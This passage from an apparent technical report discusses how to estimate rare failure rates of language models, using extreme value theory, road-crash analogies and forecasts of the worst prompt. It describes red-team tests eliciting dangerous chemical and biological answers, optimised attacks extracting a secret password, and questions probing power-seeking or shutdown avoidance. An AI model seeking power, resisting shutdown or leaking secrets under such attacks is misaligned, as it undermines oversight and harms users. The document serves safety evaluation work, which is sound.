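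The file-conversion task also shows how much the results depend on how failure is judged. In the direct counts for its two later versions, every failing program used the safe method to load a file but did not handle one type of error. The benchmark's security test counted these programs as failures, although they did not demonstrate unsafe behaviour. A team that cared only about exploitable code would have defined failure differently, and the altered model's answers might have covered those failures better.

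A false alarm can distort a reweighted estimate more than one from an ordinary sample. In the earlier example with a rate of one in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 answers has 200 harmful ones, each weighted at 1/2,000, for a total of 0.1. If the judge also wrongly flags one refusal that is equally likely under both models, that refusal has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to 11 in 10,000. A person could catch such errors with little effort by checking the flagged answers with the largest weights.

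Most of the evidence comes from small models and short outputs.

| Source | What varies | Models tested | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Input | One to four layers | Gradients or activations |
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | Input | One to four layers | Activations |
| Kim and colleagues | Input | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Answers only |
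| Angell and colleagues | Output | Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | Ability to alter activations, and token probabilities |
| Liu and colleagues | Output | A small story model, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Partial answers, and activations for the best results |
| Dorman and colleagues | Output | A small story model | Answers only |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Output | Qwen3-8B | Token probabilities from two versions |

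A developer has all of this access, as does anyone studying a model with downloadable weights. An outside evaluator testing a company's closed model may see only its answers. Kim and colleagues' method needs no other access to the model, but it does require a template that generates inputs with known probabilities and a way to check every answer, and ordinary user requests come with neither.

Dorman and colleagues say that their method works through a standard online service because it needs only completed answers, but the service would also have to let the evaluator supply the start of an answer for the model to continue. Liu and colleagues' method has the same requirement, and without access to the model's activations it can be less efficient than direct sampling. Comparing two versions of a model is even harder for an outside evaluator, because the company would have to provide token probabilities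 from a less safe version that it may never have released.

Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. They explain how to extend their method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but have not tested it on either. In a conversation, the evaluator needs a model of what the user will say next, and an error in that model would affect the estimated failure rate even if the sampling were perfect.

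## Can failure rates be extrapolated beyond the test?

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting must produce some failures, but extrapolation can work without any because it uses the runs that came closest to failing. The methods in this section extrapolate from a small amount of use to a much larger amount, whereas the previous section extrapolated from one version of a model to another.

Such extrapolations rely on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that Fisher and Tippett pioneered in 1928 and hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Its central result concerns the largest of many independent values from the same distribution. For a wide range of distributions, this maximum, once rescaled, approximately follows a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution.

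A related result covers all the values above a high threshold. Once a value has passed the threshold, the chance that it goes at least y further is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from the data. If ξ is 0, the chance falls exponentially, as e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, it falls more slowly. If ξ is negative, it reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, so there is a largest possible value.

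Small differences in the shape parameter ξ greatly change the probabilities far from the data. With σ = 1, the chance of going 2 units past the threshold is 11% if ξ is −0.1, 14% if ξ is 0 and 19% if ξ is 0.2. The chance of going 10 units past it is zero if ξ is −0.1, one in 22,000 if ξ is 0 and one in 243 if ξ is 0.2. Estimating ξ from 100 values above the threshold gives a standard error of about 0.1, so these curves would be hard to tell apart.

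### From near-misses to crashes

Road researchers use the theory to predict crashes from near-misses. A common measure is the time to collision, how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. The analyst records the shortest time in each encounter and treats a crash as a time of zero. Reversing the sign turns the shortest times into the largest values, so the formula gives the chance that an encounter already below, say, 1.5 seconds reaches zero.

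An early study, *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006), predicted right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), it measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. At seven intersections, the prediction fell within the confidence interval from past crash records. The predictions were very uncertain because each site was observed for only eight hours. In a simulation, three to six weeks of observation matched the precision of four years of crash counts.

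Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated near-misses instead of observing them, so that planners could assess a junction before building it. They simulated drivers with a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They ran five one-hour simulations of each of five intersections in Leeds and compared the predicted crash frequencies with police records for 2021 to 2023.

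Fitting each hour separately and averaging the results gave five predictions that all fell within the 95% intervals from the crash records. Pooling the five hours before fitting gave three that did. This agreement is limited evidence for the method, because the records contained only 17 crashes and the intervals were wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every intersection would also have fallen within all five.

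One of the pooled failures shows how much the fitted shape matters. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, σ = 0.42 and ξ = −0.33, the fitted curve ended 1.27 seconds past the threshold. It therefore gave a crash zero probability, although the real intersection had two crashes in three years.

The step from near-misses to a yearly crash count is also questionable. Liu and colleagues multiply the fitted crash chance by the number of hours in a year and divide by the hours simulated. The fitted chance applies to each close encounter, but they don't multiply by the number of encounters, which makes the predictions too low. They also treat every hour of the year like the weekday morning peak they simulated, which makes the predictions too high. The predictions may therefore agree with the crash records partly by luck.

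Counting the simulated crashes directly gave much worse estimates. One intersection had 27 crashes in five simulated hours, or about 47,000 a year, compared with fewer than three a year in reality. Three other intersections had no simulated crashes. The model had learned from many near-misses but few if any crashes, so it could be accurate on near-misses without being accurate on crashes.

Predicting crashes from near-misses requires assuming that crashes are the most extreme near-misses. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states this assumption explicitly, but *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) reports that some researchers believe the two are mutually exclusive kinds of event. Distraction, which the 2018 paper cites as the cause of 30% of police-reported crashes in the United States, is a good reason to doubt the assumption.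 An attentive driver in heavy traffic may have many near-misses and always brake in time, while a driver looking at a phone may hit a stopped car without having had any.

Crash rates are even harder to estimate from near-misses when the car is driverless. A car that reacts faster than a person can leave smaller margins without crashing more often. A car that cannot detect some kind of obstacle may hit one without having had any near-misses with that kind before. Near-misses can still be useful for other purposes. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) notes that the validity of such a measure depends on the purpose of the study. For example, hard braking might show which roads are more dangerous without giving a crash rate for any of them.

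### Forecasting the worst prompt

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a language model will fail when given that prompt. Two prompts may both get safe answers in a test, even though one would cause a failure once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

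The tester first measures the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts and converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

Next, the tester takes the ten highest scores. A share i/m of the test prompts score at least as high as the i-th highest, and this share is an estimate of the survival probability S, the chance that a new prompt would score that high. The tester fits a straight line to the ten points:

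log S = aψ + b.

The worst of n prompts should be roughly as bad as the level that one prompt in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line passes through one in a million at the tenth-highest score and one in 10,000 at the highest. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by a third of its current value.

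| Number of prompts (n) | Exponent (−log₁₀ p) | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (the whole test) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it is based on. If the line passed through 3 in 10,000 at the highest score instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 6% instead of 1.7%.

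The Gumbel shape implies a straight line for the highest scores. The reason for expecting this shape rather than the other two is only an analogy. A language model's training error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, and Jones and colleagues suggest that searching more prompts for the worst one is a similar kind of optimisation.

They tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the score of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A log-normal fit, which uses all the scores instead of only the highest, was too low 72% of the time.

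The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

As a stand-in for failure, these tests also used the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence about each substance, which takes very little computing to calculate. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts. At 100 answers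 per prompt, a test of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 answers and still miss most elicitation probabilities far below one in 100.

The method also worked on milder inputs. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast for the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. A model may act differently in an open-ended task than it does in multiple-choice questions.

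### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, split the forecast error into parts:

forecast − actual worst score ≈ sampling error + curvature − missing failure form.

The first part is too high on average, even if the true tail is straight. The ten highest scores vary by chance, which tends to make the fitted line too flat, and a flatter line reaches higher scores when the tester extends it. The bias grows the further ahead the tester forecasts. If the line in the table were exactly right, the correct figure for 100,000 prompts would be 1.7%, but a forecast with the average error would give about 6%. Jones and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their results.

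Overprediction is the safer mistake, though it could delay the release of a model that is safe enough. The 34% figure reflects this overprediction. Even if a tester knew exactly what level one prompt in n reaches, the worst of n prompts would exceed it 63% of the time. Forecasts that are too low only 34% of the time are therefore well above that level on average.

The second part arises when the tail is not straight. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. A distribution can belong to the Gumbel family without having a straight tail. For example, the maximum of many values from a normal distribution approaches the Gumbel shape, but the logarithm of the normal distribution's survival probability curves downwards.

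Schwarzer and Niekum checked real conversations from WildChat, using scores such as answer length and toxicity. Forecasts for 50,000 messages based on 5,000 were too high on average for four of the five scores. They think this is because the scores have a natural upper limit, which the larger sample approached and the line didn't account for.

The third part is the most dangerous, because it makes the forecast too low. Suppose one query in 3,000 triggers a failure form that has nothing to do with the others. A test of 1,000 queries will miss it with probability

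(1 − 1/3,000)^1,000 ≈ 72%.

This type of query should arise about 333 times in a million. If half of them fail, the model will produce about 167 failures of a kind that did not influence the forecast. The ten highest scores would come from other queries and could fit a line perfectly.

If the test included the new form only once, the forecast would still be unreliable. One very high score among nine ordinary ones would change the slope, so the forecast would depend heavily on whether the test happened to include that score. The test would need about 30,000 queries for the new form to supply all ten of the highest scores.

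### Training for predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a larger "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, and penalise the model for the forecast error. A simple version often made failures predictable by making them more likely, so the researchers blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a prompt.

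In their main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a one-word password secret. Each test had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891. About three of the 891 were attacks that a program had optimised to extract the password, and the tests usually included no such attacks. After training, the typical forecast error on new passwords fell from a factor of about 60 to less than 2. The training also reduced the chance of a leak on the worst prompt about as much as ordinary safety training did, and it changed the model's behaviour in normal conversations far less than ordinary safety training did.

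The benefit was much smaller for the larger Qwen3-8B. The typical error fell from a factor of about 12 to about 9, in only three runs. In another experiment, where a program had to cross an 8-by-8 grid while avoiding traps, ordinary training improved the forecasts about as much as the new method did, although the new method was more accurate after a simple correction to both sets of forecasts.

The larger limitation is that the researchers chose the rare failure form and put it in the training data. The improvement carried over to new passwords, but these were new cases of a known attack. A developer cannot use this method directly against a failure form that nobody has found.

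### New wordings of known requests

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst of n unseen prompts without fitting a line. If F is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, then

chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it = 1 − F^n.

For example, if 1% of test prompts fail more than a tenth of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. But if no test prompt exceeds the threshold, the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts, so this method cannot predict a prompt worse than any in the test.

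They tried it on the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests described earlier, using a random 30% as the test and the other 70% as the unseen prompts. The forecasts were close to the results at several thresholds. However, each request had 25 wordings, so almost every request had wordings in both groups. The experiment therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already in the test, but not for new requests.

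Their importance sampling could still improve Jones and colleagues' forecasts, because it estimates the probability of any harmful answer rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. It would also estimate much lower probabilities than 100 direct samples can.

### How far the checks reach

| Source | Data used for the forecast | What the researchers compared it with | Approximate reach |
|---|---|---|---|
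| Songchitruksa and Tarko | 8 hours of traffic at each site | Past crash records | More than 1,000 times |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 simulated hours at each site | 3 years of crash records | 5,000 times |
| Jones and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 prompts | Worst of up to 90,000 prompts | Up to 900 times |
| Schwarzer and Niekum, password test | 44 prompts | Worst of 891 prompts | 20 times |
| Angell and colleagues | About 2,300 prompts | About 5,400 prompts | 2.3 times |

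The road studies extrapolate furthest, but they had few crashes to compare with, so even a poor forecast could have seemed accurate. The language-model studies could check their forecasts far better, but they extrapolated less far. Going from a test of 1,000 prompts to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT receives in a day requires extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues argue that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. On the line in the table, the worst prompt's chance of failure would rise from 0.01% to about 50% over that range, with no data in between to show whether the line stays straight.

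A tester can check some of the assumptions. The ten highest scores should lie close to a line, and a line fitted to 100 of the test prompts should predict the worst of the other 900. The test prompts also have to resemble real use, as with the earlier methods.

A tester cannot check that failures beyond the test belong to the same tail as those inside it. A larger test can still miss rarer forms of failure. With 9,000 queries, the chance of missing a form that occurs once in 3,000 queries falls to 5%, but the chance of missing a one-in-30,000 form is 74%, and that form should still arise about 33 times in a million queries.
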